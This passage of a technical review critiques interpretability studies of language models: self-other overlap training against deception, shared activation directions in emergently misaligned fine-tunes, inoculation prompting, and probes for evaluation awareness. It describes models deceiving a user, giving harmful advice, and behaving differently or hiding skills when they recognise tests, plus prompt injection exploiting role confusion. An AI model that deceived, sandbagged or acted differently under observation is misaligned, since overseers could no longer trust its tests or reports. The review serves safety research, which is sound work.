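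A model could also get a perfect score just by learning to name the room that the prompt mentions last, because that is the honest answer in all the published scenario texts. Mistral can't have followed this rule consistently, since it still deceived Bob in Treasure Hunt, but the results for Gemma and CalmeRys are compatible with it. Reversing the order of the rooms would show whether those two models follow the rule. Another test could have Bob ask for the cheap object, so that the honest answer is no longer the room with the expensive one.

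Carauleanu and colleagues tested whether the trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. In a scenario called Perspectives, the model and Bob each find the same kind of object in a different room, and the model has to say where Bob thinks his object is. Mistral and Gemma stayed at 100% accuracy, and CalmeRys fell to 95.2%. The test is fairly easy because the prompt states where Bob saw the object, and the correct room is again the last one mentioned.

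The models' explanations also give some reason for caution. In one example, the trained Mistral correctly directed Bob to the espresso machine but described a plastic fork in the other room as "a decoy to mislead others". Training had changed the recommendation without producing an accurate account of the situation. The workshop version acknowledges that some honest answers came with what looked like after-the-fact justifications.

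### Controls for a difference between self and other

Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, object that the method rests mainly on intuition and relies on correctly identifying representations of self and other. Four controls would address this:

| Control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Pairs about two other people, such as Alice and Bob | Whether the model's representation of itself differs from its representation of others more than others differ among themselves |
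| Paraphrases that are both about the model | How much of the error comes from wording alone |
| Scale-free distances, such as the cosine of centered activations | Whether the activations became more similar in direction or only shorter |
| Fine-tuning with the same loss on unrelated pairs | Whether the drop in deception requires pairs about self and other |

Fine-tuning on unrelated prompt pairs is the most important of these controls for the claim about honesty. If making the model's activations on prompts about Alice and Bob more alike reduced deception just as much, self-other overlap would not be the cause.

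Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, use similar controls to study a different kind of self-other distinction. They put the same text in an assistant, user or system message, so that only its role in the chat template differs. For each layer they compute

R = D(user, system) / average of D(assistant, user) and D(assistant, system),

where D is the distance between the activations for the same text in two roles. A low R means that the assistant's message stands apart from the other two. Uniform shrinkage changes all three distances equally, so it leaves R unchanged.

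In 13 of 25 models, the assistant's messages were distinct from user and system messages by this measure and its counterparts for the other roles. In the other 12, the assistant's message differed from user and system messages no more than those differed from each other. A large distance between self and other in one of these 12 models would not show that the model represents itself in a special way.

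As a further baseline, Li and colleagues changed one ordinary word in a sentence before the text, such as "hospital" to "school". They compared the effect on the model's next-word predictions with the effect of moving the text from a user message to an assistant message. In models that could recognize their own messages, the median effect of the word change was 8% of that of the role change. In models that neither recognized their messages nor set them apart, it was 81%. For one model, Qwen3.8-27B, they repeated the distance comparison with cosine, with standardized coordinates and without the most variable 1% of coordinates, and the result held each time.

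Even this design did not remove every effect of the template. Qwen3.8-27B's template adds an empty reasoning block to assistant messages. With that block, the model's own message was distinct in all 64 layers. Without the block and with reasoning turned off, the message was distinct in only nine layers, and the model's probability of recognizing it as its own fell from 0.79 to 0.10. With reasoning turned on, the message was still distinct in 51 layers.

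Comparing how different directions respond can provide another, limited control. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, computed directions for pain, fear and other negative states in 25 models. The pain direction responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering, while the fear direction showed the opposite pattern. A general rise in all negative states can't explain this, but a single difference in wording between the two sets of scenarios still could, because the resulting change in activations can point partly along one direction and partly against the other.

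Carauleanu and colleagues suggest extending their training to the "assistant" and "user" tags in chat templates. But when Li and colleagues replaced a few coordinates of a user message's activations with those of an assistant message, models began to claim the user's text as their own. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, exploits this kind of confusion about sources. Training that makes the two roles more alike could therefore make a model more vulnerable to such attacks, even if it reduced deception.

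## Shared directions in emergently misaligned models

Training a model on one narrow kind of harmful text can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports.

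Also in 2025, Soligo and colleagues studied whether models trained on different data become misaligned in the same way. They computed a difference-of-means direction for misalignment at each layer of each fine-tuned model. The cosine similarities between different models' directions were above 0.8 in all but four layers. They concluded that the models converge on one representation of misalignment.

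Chance can't explain such cosines, even with an effective dimension as low as 20. By the same arithmetic as for a common mean, two directions have a cosine of 0.8 if they share a component twice as long as each one's unrelated component. The cosine alone can't show whether that shared component represents misalignment or something else common to the models' training or input text.

### What the models share besides misalignment

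Nadaf points out that Soligo and colleagues' models are independent across datasets and training setups, but not across base models, because all started from one checkpoint. The models also share a chat template, evaluation questions and a response format. Most of the training data have the same form, in which a user asks for advice and an assistant gives bad advice.

What a difference of means cancels depends on the contrast. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, describe Soligo and colleagues' direction as a difference within the fine-tuned model's own activations. Nadaf describes it as a contrast between the fine-tuned model and its starting point. The two designs leave different things behind:

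| Shared feature | Misaligned minus aligned answers in one model | Fine-tuned minus original model on the same text |
|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | Its common mean cancels, but all the models still represent topics and styles in similar ways | The same |
| Chat template | The constant part cancels | The constant part cancels |
| Evaluation questions | Cancel only if each question supplies equal shares of both kinds of answer | The constant part cancels |
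| Response format | Remains if misaligned answers differ in length or tone | Remains where training changed how the model represents it |
| Advice-style training data | A shift that training adds to every activation cancels | The shift remains |

The evaluation questions are unlikely to cancel in the first design. In one of Nadaf's fine-tuned models, the misalignment rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others, so misaligned answers come from a different mix of questions than aligned ones. If the models misbehave on the same questions, this difference in mix enters all their directions. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the standard questions also substantially shifts the measured misalignment. Computing the difference between misaligned and aligned answers separately for each question and then averaging would remove the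 effect of the question mix.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, also found high cosines between directions from different models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and computed each model's direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless answers from the average for harmful ones. Cosines among the medical, financial and sports models' directions were 0.65 to 0.81. The medical model's direction also had cosines of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of models trained on bad legal and security advice.

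Similar harm directions don't show that these models have acquired the same character. When asked which of two AI systems they resembled, the medical, financial and sports models chose the misaligned one in 96–100% of trials. The legal, security and insecure-code models always chose the aligned one, although they too gave many harmful answers.

The directions might simply separate harmful text from harmless text. Researchers could check this by running the same answers through the original Qwen model and computing its direction. If that direction is as close to the fine-tuned models' directions as those are to one another, the original model already had the representation, and the cosine similarities are not evidence that training created it.

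### Training data in another format

Li, Dai and colleagues tested whether the agreement survives a change in the training data's format. They extracted directions from fine-tuned versions of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The training datasets covered medical advice, financial advice, insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. They also rewrote the medical and aesthetic data as requests to complete a function, without changing the content.

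| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
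| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Qwen results are the most informative because they separate format from subject. The directions are similar when both datasets are ordinary chat, even though medical advice and musical taste have little in common. Rewriting the medical advice as code lowers the cosine to 0.46. Format therefore accounts for much of the similarity, or at least determines whether it appears.

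However, a low cosine doesn't rule out a shared misalignment component. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, note that training on insecure code makes a model's answers to general questions more code-like as well as more harmful. Suppose two directions share the same misalignment component, but one also has an orthogonal code component three times as long. Their cosine is then 1/√10, or 0.32. Noise could lower it further, since code-format data produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, which leaves fewer misaligned answers for estimating the direction.

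*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that, in a model that had not yet become misaligned, the second-strongest direction for insecure code closely resembled the strongest direction for toxic text. This suggests that the two domains may be linked, but the paper compared nine pairs of directions, and the highest of nine cosine similarities will exceed a typical one by chance.

Li, Dai and colleagues also tested the directions by ablation. Olmo trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own direction at layer 32 lowered this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase is hard to explain if the same direction causes misalignment in both models. However, the experiment had no random direction as a control, so removing some other prominent direction might also have raised the rate.

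They propose instead that misalignment spreads most to prompts that the original model represents as similar to the training data. They measured the cosine distance between each of 822 prompts and the average training prompt in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of answers after fine-tuning averaged −0.73. The correlation was about −0.07 for the original models' answers, so the result doesn't merely reflect prompts that always provoke bad answers.

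The correlation describes averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at the layer where it was strongest, so it overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The distance is also raw cosine distance, so when a common mean dominates both activations, a prompt that deviates far from that mean will look distant whatever its content. In one Gemma 3 model, every cosine was between 0.95 and 0.99, and switching to Euclidean distance reversed the correlation because that measure mostly tracked the activations' lengths. Subtracting the mean activation of a separate set of prompts before measuring distance would show how much of the relation depends on content.

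### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Narrow fine-tuning also changes activations on text unrelated to the training data, which gives two models another way to look alike. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrated this in 33 fine-tuned models, six of them emergently misaligned:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text.
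2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's for each of the first five tokens.
3. Average the differences at each position, and translate the result into words by inserting it into a prompt and recording the model's predictions.

For a model trained on risky financial advice, the most likely words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Adding the average difference to the model's activations made it write text resembling its training data, even in response to unrelated requests. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad training objective for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts.

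Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, a model can lower its training loss by representing finance all the time. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's, predictions got worse on the training data but improved on ordinary text in two of three models. Mixing in one sample of ordinary text for every ten training samples weakened the trace considerably, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

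A shared style of advice could raise cosines between models even without shared misalignment. Suppose fine-tuning on any advice dataset adds one component for confident personal advice and another for the dataset's topic. If the advice component is twice as long as each topic component, and the topic components are orthogonal to it and to each other, two models' activation differences have a cosine of 0.8 even with no misalignment component.

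This explanation applies directly to published cosines that are based on differences between a fine-tuned model and its original. But when misaligned and aligned answers from one model are compared, any part of the trace that is equally strong in both cancels, and only the part that is stronger in misaligned answers remains. Much of the readable trace also concerns the topic, which would lower the cosine between a model fine-tuned on medical data and one fine-tuned on financial data.

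Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured how fine-tuning shifts the activations of prompts, and found that evaluation prompts shifted in directions similar to those of the training prompts. One of their measures reconstructs each evaluation prompt's shift from the average training shift plus the main directions in which training shifts vary. The cosine between the reconstruction and the real shift can be high just because fine-tuning adds the same offset to every prompt's activations. If the offset has length 3 and a prompt's shift deviates from it by a perpendicular vector of length 1, the offset alone gives a cosine of 3/√10, or about 0.95.

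Models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts would be the best baseline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes 104 such controls, which match harmful fine-tunes in prompts, domain and format but differ in the answers. On average, their measured misalignment hardly changed (−0.023). A Ministral model trained on secure code reached 0.275, but no other control exceeded 0.090. If the medical and financial controls also shift activations in similar directions, the shared format explains that part of the agreement among the harmful fine-tunes.

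Controls built from real answers may be less reliable because they can also cause misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to the same chemistry questions from an online forum. Both sets produced broad misalignment, although the downvoted answers produced more.

### Evidence from ablation and steering

The evidence for convergence includes ablation experiments as well as cosines. Nadaf reports that when Soligo and colleagues removed one model's layer-24 direction from all its layers, misaligned answers fell from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it only at layer 24 lowered them to 4%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment. As with refusal directions, a common mean can't explain these effects on behavior.

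Nadaf tested the related idea that fine-tuning activates a representation of a reckless speaker already present in the original model. Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B the same responses under system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Since the response tokens were identical, differences in their activations had to come from the system prompts. In each of four domains, the main directions of these differences form a four-dimensional "persona subspace".

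The subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nadaf compares this with 0.00078, the overlap expected between random four-dimensional subspaces in 5,120 dimensions. As with cosines, this baseline is too low. If activations varied in only 20 directions, random subspaces would overlap by 4/20, or 0.2. Repeating any contrast across domains can also create overlap. Subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, by 0.801, though most of the shared persona subspace lay outside the shared style subspace.

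The interventions are much stronger evidence, because they include random controls:

| Intervention | Effect of the persona subspace | Effect of the random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it throughout fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | 27.5% remain |
| Removing it after fine-tuning | 36% fewer misaligned answers | 1.6% more |
| Adding it to the original model | Misaligned answers rise from 0% to 45.4% | None appear |

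These results indicate that the subspace can cause misalignment and that fine-tuning normally relies on it. But removing it also prevented the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf acknowledges that the intervention may remove the ability to play any bad character, and the random subspace may have carried much less of the activation. A 2026 study by Drake and Eberstadt, which Nadaf summarizes, partly addresses the first concern. In that study, removing a persona direction during training lowered misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% for a random control, and the model kept its narrow coding skill.

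Nadaf also compared the activation shifts in three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. After removing a component common to the shifts, Nadaf found a similarity index of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights. However, random changes don't teach a model to give advice, so this baseline doesn't control for the format the three models share.

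In another of Nadaf's experiments, training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of fixed misaligned answers by 128.2 units, and training on harmless data raised it by 115.2. When the models wrote their own answers, 26.9% were misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0% after training on the harmless data. The harmless baseline therefore shows that most of the increase in log-probability was unrelated to misaligned behavior.

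Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components instead of shared directions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on medical, financial and sports advice and ranked 368 attention heads by how far each moved the original model's activations toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with the original model's outputs:

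| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Coherence did not fall, and replacing the medical model's five heads in a harmlessly trained medical model hardly changed its preferences. Copying the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another restored 59% to 119% of the heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore contribute to misalignment and are partly interchangeable, although the tests of both effects used only nine prompts.

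The overlap in rankings is weaker evidence of convergence. All three models share a base model, a training recipe and a random seed. Haseeb and Tahir also computed every direction from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. This shared setup would probably produce similar directions, and similar rankings of the attention heads that write to them, even if the models became misaligned in different ways. Ranking the heads of a model trained on harmless data by the same method would provide a baseline.

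The interventions in these studies support a partly shared mechanism among advice-trained models with the same base. They don't establish that every form of emergent misalignment uses this mechanism, and the ablation with insecure code suggests that some forms don't. Separately trained base models have different coordinates, so a raw cosine between their directions means little. Testing whether different base models share the mechanism therefore requires comparing the effects of interventions.

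### Activation similarity and inoculation prompts

Inoculation prompting is a proposed way to prevent emergent misalignment. During fine-tuning, researchers add a system prompt that explicitly asks for the bad behavior, then leave it out when they use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* reports that models trained this way show much less of the behavior than models trained on the unmodified data.

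The behavior can return when a later prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. The inoculation prompt told them to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might have. The models never identified as Hitler without a system prompt, but did so 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Slight paraphrases of the prompt also had a strong effect, but deleting just "well-known" or "20th-century" eliminated it.

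Other models respond more to a particular token than to its meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a specially trained token to mark the context where bad behavior belonged. Prompts that negated the inoculation instruction often still triggered misaligned answers, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* finds that textual similarity to the inoculation prompt only partly predicts such relapses. It also finds that prompts are more likely to bring the behavior back when they produce activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt. This fits the Hitler example, where the words alone were a poor predictor.

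Comparing activations with text is a useful control for whether activation similarity merely detects repeated words, but it isn't enough to show that the activations represent access to the suppressed behavior. Word overlap misses paraphrases, so activations could outperform it just by capturing meaning, and a separate text-embedding model would be a stronger baseline. The system prompts also share a template, so the cosine should be centered on the mean for other system prompts of similar length.

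In the fine-tuned model, two prompts may also have similar activations because both are about to produce a misaligned answer, in which case the similarity is part of the relapse it is meant to predict. Measuring activations in the original model would avoid this problem. Another baseline could replace the inoculation prompt with one from an unrelated experiment. If similarity to that prompt predicts relapse equally well, the measure is detecting a general property of system prompts, such as an instruction to adopt a character.

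## Evaluation-awareness probes

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves during a test as it would in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test could refuse harmful requests only when it thinks it is being tested, or hide a dangerous skill until after its release. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from real use.

Developers usually look for this awareness by having another model search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being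 tested in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Asking the model directly has a different drawback, because the question itself suggests a test. Reading activations could in principle avoid both problems.

### A direction built from answer letters

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such a probe for Llama-3.3-70B. The version they chose for most of their experiments comes from about 200 pairs of prompts. In the published example, both prompts ask whether the model knows that it is undergoing an evaluation and offer the choices "(A) Yes" and "(B) No". One prompt ends with the answer A and the other with B. The method has three steps:

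1. Record the activation of the answer letter in each prompt, at every layer.
2. Subtract the average for deployment answers from the average for testing answers, and scale the result to length 1.
3. For a new prompt, take the dot product of each token's activation with this direction, and average over the tokens.

The question's topic cancels in step 2. The answer letter also cancels, because Nguyen and colleagues balanced the letters across pairs. But if most pairs follow the published example, the direction also contains the difference between "yes" and "no".

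The researchers tested the probe on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labeled as testing and half as deployment. It reached an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23 of 80, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because they chose its layer by its score on these same items but tried the random directions only at that layer.

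When Nguyen and colleagues applied the probe to four sets of deception tests, it labeled between 37% and 100% of the prompts as tests. They conclude that current safety tests may look artificial to models. They also told the model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, then tried to restore its accuracy. Steering with the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The weak steering result doesn't refute the probe, since a model told to underperform doesn't need to recognize a test to do so.

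### Conflicting claims about model size

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, used the same contrastive pairs and 400 test items on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each model by the distance between 0.5 and the AUROC of its best layer. The score rose with model size, and they describe the relation as a power law that could forecast awareness in larger models. The main analysis included five sizes of Gemma 3 but only one or two sizes of each other family. They left out Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, and cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data.

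In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) included Qwen and found no such law. Depth in this table is the position of the best layer, from 0 (first) to 1 (last). The last column shows how well each model classified the same items when asked.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
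| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8% |
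| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5% |

As model size increases, the score falls in Gemma 2 and rises and falls in Qwen 2.5. A one-billion-parameter Llama model has the highest score, but it did no better than chance when asked.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chaudhary and colleagues also found no increase with size in Qwen 2.5, the family both studies tested. The researchers disagree about whether Qwen should count, and they found opposite trends in different generations of Gemma.

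Manek emphasizes that the best layer moves from late to early as Qwen and Gemma models grow, and suggests that larger models may represent the evaluation context before they begin more complex reasoning about the task. The most extreme case, Qwen 2.5 14B, has a simpler explanation. Its best layer is at a depth of 0.021, which is the first of its 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. At that point, a token's activation is just its fixed vocabulary vector and contains nothing from the rest of the prompt. Averaging dot products over these vectors amounts to a weighted word count. The AUROC of 0.754 therefore shows that the testing and deployment items contain different words, not that the model represents the evaluation context early.

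### Crossing format with context

Testing items often look like benchmark questions, and deployment items often look like chat. Devbunova, in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by crossing context (evaluation or deployment) with format (benchmark or free-form). The study trained probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B. The usual probe saw only benchmark questions and free-form chat, while a second probe saw examples from all four cells. The percentages are the share of prompts that each probe labeled as evaluations at layer 24:

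| Context and format | Source | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark format | Three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, free-form | Opening lines from MuTual, a dialogue-reasoning test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, free-form | Real chatbot requests from ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark format | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

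The usual probe's labels followed the prompt's format in every cell. Layout mattered more than tone: when the chatbot requests were rewritten in academic language with their layout unchanged, the probe still labeled almost all of them as deployment. Results were similar from layer 8 to layer 31.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the difference in context. But both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and both evaluation cells come from other datasets, so a probe could get the same results by detecting the source. The second probe's results on the opening lines from MuTual make this explanation more likely. It labeled every one of them an evaluation, although a single line of dialogue, without the question that made it a test item, contains little sign of a test. Content could also have leaked between training and test data, because the rewritten prompts are versions of the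 free-form ones and a random split could put one version in each set.

Prompts from new sources provide a partial check. Devbunova ran both probes on 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe labeled any of them an evaluation. Probes that only detect a prompt's source could produce this result because the sources were unfamiliar. The result is also compatible with a working awareness probe, since a plain harmful request could come from a real user. A stronger test would use the same tasks in deployment and evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes a suitable procedure, in which researchers summarize tasks from real deployments and run them again in an evaluation environment. The study measures behavior, but researchers could record activations in the same runs.

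Calling the 94.5% errors is also questionable, because a model can reasonably infer from a multiple-choice layout that it is being tested, in which case format is part of what it recognizes. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify the context of Devbunova's prompts. The best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491 because it relied on format and misclassified nearly all of the reformatted deployment prompts. The usual probe's output on these prompts therefore matched the model's own classifications, while the repaired probe's output differed from them.

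A model's answer to a direct question may not reflect what it registers unprompted, so this doesn't validate the usual probe. But it means that the experimenter's label for a prompt is a poor standard for judging a probe of the model's beliefs. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. Even when a system prompt said that the model was in deployment, models indicated in 15% to 55% of cases that they were being evaluated, depending on the style of the prompt.

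### Thirty-six wrappers around the same tasks

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, varied the wrapper instead of the task. Noël wrote six wrappers that announce an evaluation, such as a red-team exercise or a certification, and six that describe deployment, such as customer support or a private chat. Pairing each evaluation wrapper with each deployment wrapper gave 36 pairs. Both prompts in each pair contained exactly the same task text.

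Noël computed a difference-of-means direction for each pair and scored it on the 400 items used in the earlier studies. The main results cover four Qwen2.5 models. These three pairs share one evaluation passage, which describes a trial monitored by human supervisors:

| Deployment passage | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
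| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |
| Average of the three | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.207 | 0.178 | |

Changing only the deployment passage can make evaluation awareness appear to rise with model size, fall, or do neither. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between awareness and size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative.

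Chance alone could produce a similarly wide range. With four models and normally distributed random scores, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, and 36 independent draws would typically run from about −0.95 to +0.95. Repeating the analysis on separate halves of the test items gives better evidence. The slopes from the two halves had a correlation of 0.776, or an estimated 0.874 for the full set of items. The trends are therefore reproducible features of each wrapper in these four models, not noise from the choice of test items. Four other models might still give different trends with the same wrappers.

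The directions also depend on the wrapper. Across ten models from four families, two directions from the same wrapper pair but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wrapper pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. The high cosine within a wrapper pair follows from the design, because identical task text cancels and leaves mainly the difference between the two wrapper passages.

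The second figure overstates the agreement between unrelated wordings, because some of the compared pairs share a passage. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a component common to all wrappers, 39.9% to the evaluation passage and 31.5% to the deployment passage. Two randomly chosen wrapper pairs have a one-in-seven chance of sharing the evaluation passage and the same chance of sharing the deployment passage. The expected cosine is therefore 0.273 + (0.399 + 0.315)/7, or 0.375, which matches the measured value. Two wrapper pairs with no passage in common should have a cosine of about 0.27.

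This common component could represent evaluation or something else that distinguishes the two sets of passages, such as a more official tone. Wrapper pairs that differ in tone but don't mention evaluation would help separate these explanations.

### Where the variance in the score comes from

A variance decomposition measures how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from each part of the experiment. Here, the parts are the model, the wrapper, the test items and their interactions. An interaction between wrapper and model means that changing the wrapper raises some models' scores and lowers others'. In the table above, the 7B model ranks first with the agent passage and last with the app service. Its scores with these two wrappers differ by 0.087, while the models' averages differ by at most 0.029.

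Over all 36 wrapper pairs, the model accounts for 0.8% of the variance. Noël summarizes the consequences with a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if differences in scores reflect only stable differences between models and 0 if they reflect none:

reliability = M / (M + W/k + I/n + R/(kn)).

M is the variance between models, W the variance from the interaction between wrappers and models, I the variance from the interaction between test items and models, and R the remaining variance. The experimenter averages over k wrappers and n blocks of test items. The published results imply that W is about 46 times M, I about 3.4 times M and R about 5 times M.

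With one wrapper and one block of items, the reliability is 1/55.4, or 0.018. An unlimited number of test items would remove I and R but not W, so the reliability would rise only to 1/47, or 0.021. An unlimited number of wrappers with the study's four blocks of items would raise it to 0.54. Only then would more test items become useful. Sixteen blocks (1,600 items) would raise the reliability to about 0.8, a conventional standard.

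A small share of variance due to the model doesn't by itself show that the method is bad. If the four models were equally aware of evaluations, even a perfect instrument would find almost no variance between them. The real problem is the large interaction, because a researcher who used one wrapper would get a seemingly precise ranking of the models, but a different wrapper would produce a different ranking. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wrappers if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. A stricter calculation, which treats the two passages in each wrapper separately, gives a requirement of 56 different evaluation passages.

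The main analysis covers only four models from one family, none larger than seven billion parameters. Noël later repeated it in two other families, with models of up to 32 billion parameters:

| Family | Number of sizes | Range of correlations with size | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
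| OLMo 2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

In every family, the correlation between score and model size is positive for some wrappers and negative for others, and the wrapper–model interaction is always larger than the differences between models. But the 0.8% figure applies only to Qwen2.5. The score increases with size under most wrappers, especially in OLMo 2, which is weak evidence for a real increase, though the word-count problem described below affects all these correlations.

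### Unstated pipeline choices

Two researchers can follow the same published description and still get different scores. Noël wrote 12 versions of the pipeline that all fit the description. They differed in which layers were eligible for the best score, whether the average included the first token and blank tokens, whether long prompts were cut, and how the prompt file encoded line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other single component. Changing the line-break encoding alone reversed a main result during the project, because it changed how the model split the text into tokens.

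Manek left out the beginning-of-sequence token when averaging activations, while Nguyen and colleagues describe an average over all tokens. This difference could matter because a massive activation at the first token would make the average depend partly on prompt length.

The chat template is another such choice. Chaudhary and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B with three templates and got a much higher score with the default one. They think this is because the developers optimized the model for that template, and they used default templates throughout. This is reasonable within one model, but defaults differ between model families, so using them doesn't make scores comparable across families.

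The 27.5% depends on which versions Noël chose to write, and the versions other researchers use might differ less. Still, the ambiguity exists in published work, since the code Manek released contains two ways of formatting the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the published scores.

### What word counts recover

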